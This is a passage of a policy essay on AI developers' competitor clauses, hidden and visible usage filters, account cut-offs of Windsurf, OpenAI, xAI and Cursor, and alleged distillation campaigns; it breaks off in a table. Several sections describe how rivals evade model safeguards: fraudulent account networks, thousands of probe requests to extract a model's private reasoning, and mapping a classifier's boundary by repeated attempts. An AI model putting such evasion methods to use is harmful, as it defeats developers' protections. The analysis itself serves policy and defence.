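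For every 1,000 earlier fallbacks, there would now be about 150. If the new classifier still catches nearly everything Anthropic wants to stop, about 850 of the 1,000 were requests that the company is now content for Fable 5 to answer. That share, about 85%, is higher than the 70% in the invented example, although Anthropic had chosen to make many of these mistakes.

The people furthest from the dangerous work, such as patients asking about laboratory results and students learning biology, gained most. Healthcare professionals also got more help with clinical tasks. Fable 5 still did not answer requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic conceded that this left it unusable for professional biology research and drug development. The company planned to serve those researchers through verified access.

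A similar rewrite of the frontier category could fairly easily exempt the travel company and the student with a toy language model. It would help a safety researcher who studies pretraining at a moderate scale less, because their requests may look just like a rival's. The case for a wide safety margin is also weaker for this category, since Anthropic described misuse in biology as potentially catastrophic but was less sure about the risks of acceleration.

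### Do the alternatives make the harm small?

A defender of the restrictions could reply that researchers lose little. Opus 5 answers the requests that the filter flags, other companies sell capable models, and anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without an account.

The fallback to Opus 5 is a good reply to complaints about occasional false positives. If Opus 5 does a task 90% as well as the blocked model, a researcher who is blocked by mistake loses a tenth of the task's value and is perhaps irritated for a minute. But the fallback doesn't help researchers who fear suspension, because they would lose Opus 5 too.

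Rival services reduce that fear because they make losing an account less harmful. In the first example, the researcher would go ahead despite the 20% risk if the harm from losing access were below 500. According to Understanding AI, the rivals' filters were also looser in June. However, the rivals' competitor clauses are no clearer about what "compete" means, so a researcher who switches may avoid the filter but still have the same doubts about the contract. A company that has built its product around Claude would also have to adapt and retest it.

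Open-weight models protect researchers more fully from losing access. Longpre and colleagues found that much of the testing they knew of used Meta's Llama 2, partly because researchers could run it on their own machines without risking an account. Llama 2 still came with conditions, including one that ended a user's licence if its outputs became part of an intellectual property lawsuit, but Meta couldn't disable a downloaded copy.

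The harm from a chilling effect is the difference in value between the project as planned and the best available substitute. If a university group's project is worth 100 with Claude and 85 with an open-weight model, the group loses 15 by switching. That estimate seems about right for help with ordinary training code, so the argument that deterred researchers can use another model is mostly correct in that case.

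An open-weight model can't replace Claude when the research is about Claude. For example, a safety researcher might want to train a small model on Claude's answers to find out whether Claude's bad behaviors carry over. That experiment would look to Anthropic very much like distillation by a competitor.

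## Do unclear restrictions allow selective enforcement?

If Anthropic noticed that experiment, it would have to decide whether the researcher was studying Claude or copying it, without a clear answer in its terms. It could close one group's account and let another continue nearly identical work. Selective enforcement means applying a restriction to some of the people who break it and not others, for reasons unrelated to the restriction's purpose.

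Unclear wording arguably allows selective enforcement because it leaves doubtful cases to whoever applies the clause. The developer applies its own competitor clause, and it competes with the customers the clause is meant to restrain. It can therefore decide doubtful cases to suit its commercial interests.

### Vagueness and the conflict of interest

In practice, developers decide most doubtful cases. An arbitrator might disagree with Anthropic's reading of "competing", and contract law puts some limits on a company's discretion, but a customer normally gets a hearing only after losing access. The wording matters less for the largest rivals. OpenAI competes with Anthropic on any reading, so the only doubt is whether a particular use of Claude counts as building a competing product.

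A developer can also enforce a clear clause selectively. If nearly every driver exceeds a limit of 55 miles per hour, the police can choose whom to stop, even though the limit is clear. Clear wording mainly makes the unfairness easier to prove. A driver fined for doing 60 can point to others who passed at 70. If the rule instead banned "unreasonable" speeds, the driver would struggle to show that the others' speeds were just as unreasonable.

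The conflict of interest is hard to avoid, because a competitor clause lets the developer decide whether its own rivals have broken the rules. But enforcement isn't always in the developer's interest. A rival may also be a large customer or an important supplier, and the developer may overlook a breach by such a company that it would punish in a smaller one. A filter that checks only the request, not who sent it, reduces this problem, although people at the company still choose what it blocks.

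Most of the public evidence on whether commercial interest has decided real cases comes from a few disputes between well-known companies.

### Three cut-offs by Anthropic

Windsurf sells a programming tool that lets users choose among several companies' models. In early June 2025, soon after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, Anthropic withdrew nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for Claude 3.x models. Windsurf complained, in what is now Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), that it had received less than a week's notice and had always been willing to pay. It found some capacity elsewhere, but had to remove the models from its free and trial plans. Users could still connect Claude with their own API keys, which was more expensive and less convenient.

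Anthropic did not publicly accuse Windsurf of a breach or cite any clause when it cut the company's access to Claude. A spokesperson first said that Anthropic was focusing on long-term partnerships, according to Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025). Within about two days, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the main reason was OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf, since it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned limited computing capacity, as The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reported. OpenAI's purchase later fell through, and Cognition, which makes the programming tool Devin, bought Windsurf. By 16 July, Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude again.

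Anthropic alleged a breach when it ended OpenAI's API access in late July 2025, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5. Its spokesperson told Wired that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". Wired's report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*, pointed to the ban on building "a competing product or service". The coverage mentions no earlier warning. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI called its use "industry standard" and said it was disappointed, since its own API remained open to Anthropic.

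It is unclear which of OpenAI's uses of Claude was the breach. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reported that OpenAI's engineers had used Claude Code to test GPT-5. VentureBeat described the use as benchmarking OpenAI's models and testing safety responses, and reported that Anthropic considered this a violation. Yet Anthropic also said it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Using Claude to write GPT-5's training code would clearly count as building a competing model. Comparing the two models' answers is a borderline case, because the results can guide further development but the comparison doesn't itself build a model. Anthropic seems to have decided that such comparisons were acceptable, but it announced this only after cutting OpenAI off.

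xAI's turn came in early January 2026. Its engineers had been using Claude through Cursor, another programming tool, and Storyboard18 reported that they found out when Claude stopped working there. Cofounder Tony Wu told staff that, according to Cursor, this was "a new policy Anthropic is enforcing for all its major competitors". People familiar with the matter told VentureBeat that Anthropic was enforcing its commercial terms, and the coverage mentions no exception for benchmarking. Wu expected the loss to hurt productivity but also to push xAI to develop its own coding models, according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI's access to its models for coding*.

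Anthropic may well have had good grounds. Kay reported in *How xAI Went From Chasing Anthropic to Powering It* that xAI had long tried to use Anthropic's technology to develop its own products. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*, xAI had trained its coding model directly on Claude's outputs for months. That would breach any reading of Anthropic's ban on training competing models.

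Wu's phrase "new policy" is harder to explain, because Anthropic had already relied on the same terms against OpenAI five months earlier. Anthropic may have knowingly tolerated rivals' breaches until January, which would suggest selective enforcement. But it may instead have been unable until then to identify rivals who reached Claude through Cursor. Wu was also repeating what Cursor had told xAI, so the phrase may not describe Anthropic's policy accurately.

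### OpenAI's decision on Cursor

OpenAI made a similar decision a year after it lost access to Claude. SpaceX, which had merged with xAI in February 2026, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. This gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the longest OpenAI's contract allowed. OpenAI would also withhold new models, including Astra, in the meantime.

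OpenAI said it was cutting off its models for SpaceX-owned Cursor because it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Shah and Kalia reported in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that Musk replied "I couldn't care less", but that Cursor's cofounder Michael Truell said Cursor was talking to OpenAI to resolve the issue. Nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models, according to IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). Developers could still use OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys.

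OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel if Cursor changed hands, so OpenAI didn't have to decide what "compete" means. Cursor knew in advance what would put its contract at risk, because anyone can check whether a company has a new owner. The clause was precise, but it still left OpenAI free to choose whether to cancel.

### What would show arbitrariness?

The clearest sign of selective enforcement would be different treatment of similar cases. Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic cofounder Tom Brown said the company planned to increase the computing capacity behind Claude in Cursor, which is nearly the opposite of how it had treated Windsurf.

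| | Windsurf, June 2025 | Cursor, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival buying the toolmaker | OpenAI | SpaceX, which had merged with xAI |
| Status of the purchase | reported, never completed | completed |
| Reported breach by the toolmaker itself | none | none |
| Anthropic's computing capacity | limited, according to Kaplan | expanded, partly with capacity rented from SpaceX |
| Anthropic's response | withdrew nearly all direct supply of Claude 3.x | promised more capacity for Claude |

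If selling Claude to OpenAI would have been odd, selling it to SpaceX seems just as odd. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX bought Cursor to compete with Claude Code and similar tools, and that the two companies were already training a model together. But Anthropic now depended on SpaceX for computing power. According to Gergely in *The Pulse*, it had agreed in May to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 graphics processors. IDC considered this a plausible reason for the different treatment. State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not explained its decision, and suggested revenue as another motive, since Cursor's users choose Claude more than any other family of models.

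Anthropic could reasonably defend the difference. Kaplan had given limited capacity as one reason for cutting off Windsurf, and the SpaceX deal eased that shortage. It would also be consistent to bar xAI's engineers from using Claude for their own work while serving the ordinary programmers who use Cursor. But Windsurf's users were ordinary programmers too, and they lost access because of who might buy the company.

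This comparison is good evidence that Anthropic's commercial interests affect whom it supplies. It is weaker evidence about unclear restrictions, because Anthropic didn't rely on one against Windsurf. The competitor clause may matter more in the future, because Cursor sells a rival to Claude Code and Anthropic could still invoke the clause if its relationship with SpaceX deteriorated.

A developer that replaces one explanation with another may be hiding its real motive. Anthropic's account of the Windsurf decision changed within days, but Kaplan's version was mostly a more specific form of the spokesperson's. A company that wants lasting partners has an obvious reason to avoid a partner that a rival is about to buy. The confusion over benchmarking in the OpenAI case is more troubling because it concerns what OpenAI did wrong.

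**Ignored breaches.** A developer might also tolerate a common breach until a rival commits it. Techzine reported that Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot all had direct access to Claude 4 when Anthropic released it in May 2025, although Anthropic already sold its own coding tool, Claude Code. Read literally, Anthropic's ban on using Claude to build a competing product covers all three. Anthropic may have approved them in private contracts, or it may interpret "competing" more narrowly. If it has only tolerated them, each could lose access if Anthropic changes its mind.

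The public record can't show which explanation is right. OpenAI says it typically uses custom contracts with large partners, but neither those contracts nor Anthropic's contracts with these companies are public. OpenAI has defended its benchmarking as industry standard, and Musk has defended his company's training on a rival's outputs in the same way. If they are right, developers overlook many breaches, but OpenAI and Musk each had an obvious reason to portray their conduct as normal.

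Even a complete list of account closures would be hard to interpret. Suppose a developer reviews 200 accounts for suspected breaches and closes 18 of the 20 that belong to rival laboratories (90%) and nine of the other 180 (5%). This difference would prove little under a competitor clause, because the clause is meant to restrain rivals. It would be much more suspicious if the developer justified the restriction on safety grounds, as Anthropic partly does for frontier development, because a rival with excellent safeguards should worry the developer less than a careless company in another business. A fair test would compare customers who posed a similar risk, and only the developer has the records to do that.

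The known cases are also unrepresentative, because journalists report on OpenAI and xAI but seldom on small start-ups that lose their accounts. Outsiders therefore have little way to tell whether Anthropic treats its small customers consistently.

### Powers to suspend and to change the terms

Developers can warn customers or throttle, suspend or terminate their access, but in most cases they can also choose to do nothing.

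Anthropic can end a business contract for convenience with 30 days' notice, but it can suspend a customer as soon as it reasonably believes that the customer has broken the competitor clause. The vaguer the clause, the easier it is to form that belief about a company that sells software, and so to avoid the 30 days' notice. A narrower definition would allow immediate suspension in fewer cases, but it would not guarantee continued access, because Anthropic could still end the contract with notice.

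Developers can usually change the wording too. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, studied the terms of 86 generative AI tools. They combined a venture-capital firm's list of the 50 most visited AI websites with a law firm's list of products that interested its clients. They collected the terms of 100 products between January and May 2025, then excluded 14 that didn't fit the study, such as those sold mainly under private contracts. At least two research assistants read each set of terms, and the two law professors resolved any differences.

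Newman and Sawicki found that 83 of the 86 sets of terms let one party change them without the other's consent. Of the 86, 76 expressly gave this power only to the provider, and 47 let the provider make changes without meaningful notice, for instance by updating the date at the top of a web page. Most US courts enforce such clauses, especially if they require some notice, but a few judges have refused.

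Anthropic does better than those 47 providers, because changes to its commercial terms normally take effect only after 30 days. The study didn't measure powers to suspend or terminate accounts, and it offers little evidence about the negotiated contracts of companies like Cursor. It establishes that providers of publicly offered AI tools normally have one-sided power over the wording of their terms.

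A change to the terms is less selective than a decision about one account, because it applies to everyone bound by them. A developer could still aim a change at one rival, for example by adding a kind of product to its prohibited uses shortly after the rival announces one. Other customers with similar products would then also be in breach, and the developer could choose which customers to pursue.

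Secrecy makes selective enforcement difficult to challenge. Newman and Sawicki found arbitration clauses in 47 of the 86 sets of terms, and 13 sets required the parties to keep disputes confidential. A customer who suspects unfair treatment may therefore be unable to find out how the developer treated others in the same position.

### The case for discretion

Suppliers can normally choose their customers, and few people would expect a laboratory to help its main rival build a better model. Gergely said AI laboratories commonly block other laboratories from using their models, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. European law doesn't generally prevent this. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that the EU's cloud-switching rules protect customers who decide to leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them.

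This argument strongly supports refusing to supply a rival but does little to justify unclear wording. A developer that doesn't want to sell to a competitor can say so, as Kaplan more or less did about Windsurf, without stretching the word "competing" to make the customer appear to be in breach. An accusation of breach can damage a company's reputation with investors and customers, so a developer should have better grounds for making one than for declining to renew a contract.

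**Reputation.** Developers also lose business if customers think they are unreliable. After Anthropic reduced Windsurf's access to its models, Windsurf cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in its tool by a quarter and promoted it as a strong alternative. Public criticism also helped persuade Anthropic to make its frontier filter visible in June 2026. But Anthropic's decision to restore Windsurf's direct access is poor evidence that reputation restrains developers, because it came only after OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf had collapsed, which removed Anthropic's main reason for the cut. Concern for reputation also protects well-known companies much better than small ones, whose complaints few people hear.

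Developers sometimes have to act quickly. If a rival is copying a model through thousands of accounts, a month's warning gives it another month of training data, and a clause that listed prohibited methods would miss new ones. IDC observed that Cursor could generate a large stream of OpenAI's outputs on programming tasks, which would be valuable for training Grok. These risks justify some discretion over when to block access, but acting quickly also causes mistakes. The week xAI lost access to Claude, Anthropic's abuse filters mistakenly banned some users during an unrelated crackdown on software that imitated Claude Code, and the company had to reverse the bans.

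The notice periods in these cases don't match the apparent danger. Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week, though it had not accused Windsurf of breaking any rule. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days, even though it believed that companies belonging to Cursor's new owner had repeatedly broken their contracts. The two developers had different contracts and different amounts of spare capacity, so this doesn't prove that either acted arbitrarily. But OpenAI withheld its newest model immediately and still gave programmers 76 days to adjust, so a developer that fears copying doesn't always have to cut off everything at once.

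## Do precise restrictions make evasion easier?

A developer that fears copying has another reason to keep its wording vague, because a rival can stop just short of an exact limit. If the developer banned help with training runs above 10²⁵ operations, a laboratory would know that it could ask for help with a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴, although the resulting model would be almost as capable.

Tax lawyers distinguish avoidance, which means reducing one's tax without breaking any rule, from evasion, which means breaking a rule and hiding it. Precise wording mostly helps people who want to avoid a restriction, because they need to know exactly where it ends. Someone willing to lie about a project needs that information much less.

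### How tax law deals with loopholes

Doreen McBarnet, a sociologist of law, uses the term "creative compliance" for obeying the words of a rule while defeating its purpose. McBarnet and Christopher Whelan studied British companies that kept debts out of their group accounts in the 1980s. A parent company had to include in those accounts any company in which it held more than half the equity shares or controlled the membership of the board. Some groups therefore set up companies that they controlled in practice but that met neither condition. In 1989 Parliament widened the definition of a subsidiary to include some companies over which the parent actually exercised a "dominant influence", a vaguer test that is harder to design around.

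In *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), the law professor David Weisbach explained why adding more detail is often a poor remedy. A simple rule can tax common transactions correctly and rare ones wrongly without losing much revenue, as long as the rare ones stay rare. But advisers look for transactions that the rule taxes too lightly and sell them to clients, which makes those transactions common. Lawmakers then write another rule, which has gaps of its own. Weisbach preferred to keep the rules simple and back them with a general anti-abuse standard.

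The US Treasury adopted an anti-abuse standard for partnerships in 1995. It lets the tax authority override the detailed rules if a main purpose of a deal was to cut the partners' tax substantially in a way that conflicts with the intent of those rules. Such standards usually work in only one direction, a feature of Weisbach's account that Levmore singled out in *Double Blind Lawmaking and Other Comments on Formalism in the Tax Law*. The authority can use the standard to collect more tax, but taxpayers can't use it to escape a rule that treats them too harshly. An AI developer that copied this approach could extend its restriction to a rival that had designed a project around the wording, but a student whose harmless project fell under the same wording couldn't use the standard to seek an exemption.

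An anti-abuse standard also brings back some of the uncertainty that the detailed rules removed. In 2010 Congress wrote into the tax code a test that judges had developed. To pass, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. Congress did not clearly specify when the test applies and left that to the courts. If a transaction fails, the taxpayer owes a penalty of 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if they did not disclose the transaction, even if they reasonably believed it was valid.

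However, this uncertainty affects far fewer people than the uncertainty a vague rule would create. Suppose a developer banned help with training runs above 10²⁵ operations and also banned arranging a project mainly to stay below that limit. A university group whose model needs 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations could ignore both bans. A laboratory planning a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations would have to consider whether it could show another reason for that size, such as its budget. If the developer had instead banned "frontier development" without giving a number, both would have to guess whether the ban covered them.

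Customers can respect a restriction's purpose only if they know what it is. Anthropic gave two reasons for its frontier category, safety and competition, so a ban on defeating the category's purpose would be unclear whenever those reasons conflict.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

In September 2025 Anthropic closed a gap much like the one in British company law. It already refused commercial service to companies based in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, as RTÉ reported. But a Chinese group could still get access through a subsidiary incorporated elsewhere. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* cites the Financial Times on a growing number of such subsidiaries in Singapore. Groups may have founded some to get American technology and others for ordinary business reasons, but a rule based on location made no distinction between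 them.

The new rule excludes any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* quotes Anthropic as saying that the rule applies to these companies "regardless of where they operate". It also covers access through cloud services. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that Anthropic wanted to limit Beijing's use of its technology for military and intelligence purposes. An executive put the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

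Most customers can apply this rule before they build anything, because a company normally knows who owns it. But the rule doesn't cover a Chinese firm that owns exactly half of a company, or one that owns 40% and can appoint most of the directors, though either may control the company as firmly as a majority owner would. The word "indirectly" is also ambiguous. If a Chinese firm owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a software company, the Chinese firm has a majority at each step but an economic share of only 36% in the software company. A drafter would also have to decide whether to add together the stakes of two unrelated Chinese investors with 30% each.

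Anthropic described its target as companies "whose ownership structures subject them to control" from places where it does not offer its products. If control is the test, the rule may also cover a company with a 40% owner in such a place, and the percentage only identifies the obvious cases. If the percentage is the test, that company can use Claude. The rule is also too broad, since it excludes a recipe app in Singapore with a Chinese majority owner.

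The earlier rule supports the case against precision, because it was clear and Chinese groups could still satisfy it by using a foreign subsidiary. But Anthropic fixed most of the problem with another fairly clear rule. A ban on companies "under Chinese influence" would have left fewer gaps but worried start-ups with Chinese investors.

No ownership threshold works against a company that hides its owner. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that the Chinese developer MiniMax built a service for reaching American models through a shell company with no obvious links to MiniMax. If MiniMax owned most of the shell, the ownership rule already covered the shell, and Anthropic's difficulty was identifying the owner.

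### The alleged distillation campaigns

The other campaigns that developers have described also look more like tax evasion than tax avoidance. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American models, according to a memo quoted in Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI also said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had disguised the origin of their requests. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters, The News reported.

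Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). None of the three had responded when TechInformed published its report. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting about 28 million responses, according to Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). By September it was accusing seven Chinese companies.

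| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not accused | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
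| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| SenseTime | not accused | no figure |

The totals cover different periods, so they exaggerate some of the differences. Alibaba's total averages about 1.6 million exchanges a day over three months, and DeepSeek's about 860,000 a day over two weeks. US agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies on 8 September (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

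Most of the public replies came before the September figures. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reported that on 21 July a Moonshot executive, Huang Zhenxin, denied that the company's new model, Kimi K3, was a distilled copy and credited Moonshot's own design innovations. It also reported that Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, had conceded that distillation could not account for K3's performance.

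Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that outside researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence about K3. China's Ministry of Commerce took the same position on 27 July and added that many US companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026).

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns to the three laboratories with "high confidence", based on network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, what other companies had seen. Outsiders can't check most of this, and Anthropic competes with every company it accused. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much they improved anyone's model.

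If the allegations are broadly true, vague wording had little to do with the campaigns. Training a rival model on millions of Claude's answers breaches Anthropic's competitor clause on any reading. In the replies above, the companies' defenders dispute the facts or call distillation normal, but they don't argue that the word "competing" was unclear. The alleged use of false identities also suggests that the laboratories knew they were breaking a rule, though it may have been the regional restriction, since a Chinese company would need a false identity to use Claude even for routine work such as payroll.

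In other cases, the line between fraud and standard industry practice is disputed (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic alleged that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors and trained on them. A better definition of "competing" would not stop such a purchase, because Anthropic's terms don't bind anyone who hasn't agreed to them.

Technical safeguards seem to have worked better than contract terms. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills, then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Nothing suggests that vaguer terms would have had the same effect.

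A clear definition would mostly help people who aren't trying to evade the restriction. In its September report, Anthropic defined illicit distillation as "an industrial-scale, covert campaign" to copy a model's capabilities without authorization. The competitor clause has no definition this specific. If it did, a safety researcher who openly trained a small model on 5,000 of Claude's answers could see that the project was allowed, while a company running thousands of fake accounts would learn nothing that made evasion easier.

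### Must a visible safeguard be broader?

Precise rules are riskier in a filter than in a contract because users can test a filter and see the result immediately. Willison quoted Anthropic as saying that it first hid its frontier filter for this reason and that invisible safeguards "can be targeted more narrowly".

Suppose a filter blocks only requests that are plainly about frontier development. Users who see the block may disguise their next request, so the developer also blocks requests that resemble disguised ones, including some from students. If users never learn about the block, they have less reason to disguise anything, and the filter can stay narrow. This argument for hiding the block is sensible, and some companies apparently do probe Anthropic's protections. Anthropic reported that one laboratory sent over 12,000 test requests to find out which would reveal Claude's private reasoning,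 then used the successful approaches in a larger campaign.

But the laboratory in that example could judge its success from the answers themselves, so withholding notices would not have stopped it. Large rivals are also more likely than honest users to detect a hidden safeguard. A laboratory that regularly measures the quality of a model's answers has a fair chance of noticing that they have become worse, while a doctoral student with one failing training run does not.

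A visible filter may also need a wide margin only at first. Anthropic narrowed its biology filter considerably within about two months, even though users could see when it acted. The company gave no figures comparing hidden and visible versions of the frontier filter. Its claim that a visible filter needs a wide margin is therefore plausible for a new safeguard that it has to release quickly, but is a weak reason to keep the filter broad permanently.

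### What can stay confidential?

Anthropic's argument was about telling users that a filter had acted on their request. A developer can also publish what it forbids or reveal how it detects violations. Customers need to know what is forbidden so they can plan a project, and they need to know when a filter has acted so they can challenge a mistake. They rarely need to know the classifier's threshold or which signs of fraud the developer's staff look for, but that information would be extremely useful to someone trying to evade the restrictions.

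*Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (Dan-Cohen, 1984) offers a way to decide what can remain confidential. It distinguishes conduct rules, which guide the public's behavior, from decision rules, which guide how officials treat people. Dan-Cohen imagined a world in which the public and officials live in separate soundproof rooms, a condition he called acoustic separation. Lawmakers could tell the public never to commit crimes, even under threat, and tell only judges to excuse people who gave in to a threat. The law would keep its full deterrent effect and still treat those people fairly. In the real world, the public hears about the excuse, so some people may resist threats less firmly.

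An AI developer's ban on using its model for frontier development is a conduct rule. Instructions to block requests that score above 0.80, or to investigate accounts with a certain pattern of payments, are decision rules. The developer could publish the conduct rule in detail and keep the decision rules secret.

Whether that is fair depends largely on whether the published or the confidential rule is stricter. Dan-Cohen pointed out that when decision rules are more lenient than conduct rules, people are unlikely to complain about escaping punishment. A developer can therefore fairly keep quiet about a decision to ignore small breaches. A confidential instruction to block work that the published restriction allows is much harder to defend, because customers would face a restriction they could not read. Every classifier also blocks some permitted requests by mistake, so a score of 0.81 doesn't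 prove that a request broke a rule, and the developer would have to judge complaints by its published wording.

Dan-Cohen, writing about criminal law, thought governments could keep their decision rules from the public without violating the rule of law, but he found the practice morally troubling and did not recommend it. Such secrecy is more troubling when a company competes with the people it judges, because confidential instructions could also hide selective enforcement.

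Notices may eventually reveal the instructions anyway. Dan-Cohen wondered in a footnote whether people could guess decision rules from patterns of outcomes. Suppose police fine drivers only above some undisclosed speed between 55 and 65 miles per hour. If a driver learned after every trip whether the police had measured the car above that speed, each result could halve the remaining range, and five trips would narrow it to about a third of a mile per hour. A classifier's boundary is far more complicated than a single speed, so finding it takes many more attempts. But each attempt takes seconds, and an evader with thousands of accounts can spread the attempts among them.

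Acoustic separation also varies between groups, as Dan-Cohen noted. A laboratory that sends millions of requests can learn a lot about the decision rules from the results, while a student who sends ten learns almost nothing. Keeping those rules confidential is therefore least effective against the evaders that most concern a developer.

This is a serious objection to detailed notices, but it doesn't justify a vague published restriction. A rival that maps the filter by trial and error has little need for the policy. A developer can slow the rival down by naming the restriction in its notices without saying what in the request triggered the filter. It can also make repeated attempts expensive, as Anthropic tries to do by charging for "frontier_llm" refusals.

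The risk is smaller for distillation, which Anthropic detects largely from patterns across many requests and accounts, so a notice about one request reveals little. The frontier filter responds to the content of requests, so its notices reveal more. Anthropic might reasonably withhold explanations from an account if it has strong evidence that the account is fraudulent, but a university group using its own name should still learn why Opus 5 answered its question.

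## How could a clear and workable restriction be written?

A developer can publish a detailed restriction while keeping its detection methods confidential. The clause below is an invented example. It covers only help with frontier development. Distillation needs its own clause because the problem there is what the customer does with the answers, even if the new model is small.

| Part | Sample wording |
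|---|---|
| Purpose | We want to keep our models from speeding up other developers' work on the most capable AI models. This restriction does not protect our products from competition. |
| Ban | You may not use our service for a listed activity if you know that the work is for a covered model, or have deliberately avoided finding out. |
| Listed activities | (a) Preparing pretraining data; (b) writing or repairing software that trains a model on more than one chip; (c) designing chips for machine learning or writing kernels for them; (d) creating exercises for a model's later training. |
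| Covered model | A general-purpose model that generates text and whose developer plans to use more than 10²⁵ operations on all stages of its training. A small test run for such a model counts as work on it. |
| Safe harbours | You may always (a) work on a model that needs less than 10²³ operations, unless it is a test run for a covered model; (b) test and compare any models and publish the results; (c) build and sell any product other than a covered model. |
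| Anti-abuse | Work on a model between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations counts as work on a covered model if we can show that a main reason for its size was to stay below the limit. |
| Review | This version applies from 1 January 2027. We will review it by 1 July 2027 and explain any change. Changes take effect 60 days after we post them, or after six months for projects already under way. |

The developer has to base the statement of purpose on either safety or competition, the two reasons Anthropic gave for its frontier category. This example uses safety, so anyone deciding a doubtful case can ask whether the project would speed up work on the most capable models. The developer then can't use the restriction against ordinary rivals. If it doesn't want to supply a company that sells a competing programming assistant, it has to use another clause or decline to renew the contract.

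The knowledge requirement protects people who can't see the whole project, such as a freelance programmer hired by a laboratory to fix training code. The freelancer needs to know only the planned size of the model, not what "frontier" means. A laboratory could exploit this by keeping its contractors ignorant, so the ban also covers people who deliberately avoid finding out. That phrase is rather vague, and a developer will seldom be able to prove what an engineer knew. But the developer can ask customers in writing about a project's size, and a customer who has answered can't plausibly claim ignorance later.

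Combining the list of activities with a threshold corrects the main fault of each. The threshold exempts a student who writes a pretraining pipeline for a toy model, and the list exempts a leading lab that wants help with payroll. The combined ban still misses research that isn't tied to a large model, and the filter will flag some permitted work because most requests don't reveal how large the planned model is.

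The safe harbours mostly repeat what the ban already leaves out, but customers can rely on them even if they and the developer disagree about the list. They would have settled two of the disputes over Anthropic's clause, because they permit both OpenAI's benchmarking and a programming assistant built on Claude. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* already contain one narrow safe harbour, under which customers of its fine-tuning service don't breach the ban on training as long as they train solely for their use of that service. The sample clause is much more generous. A rival could abuse it by presenting experiments for its next flagship model as general research, so the phrase "test run" would probably cause the most arguments.

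The anti-abuse provision has no effect below 10²³ operations, which is about what it takes to train a seven-billion-parameter model on 2.4 trillion tokens. Anyone who plans a larger model would be wise to record why they chose its size. The review date keeps the threshold from becoming obsolete without anyone noticing. The transition period protects a start-up that is halfway through a project, but a rival could also use it by starting a project just before a change and continuing for six months under the old limit.

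### The six projects again

| Project | Answer | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Travel company's embedding model and reranker | permitted | none |
| University group's model with one billion parameters | permitted | none |
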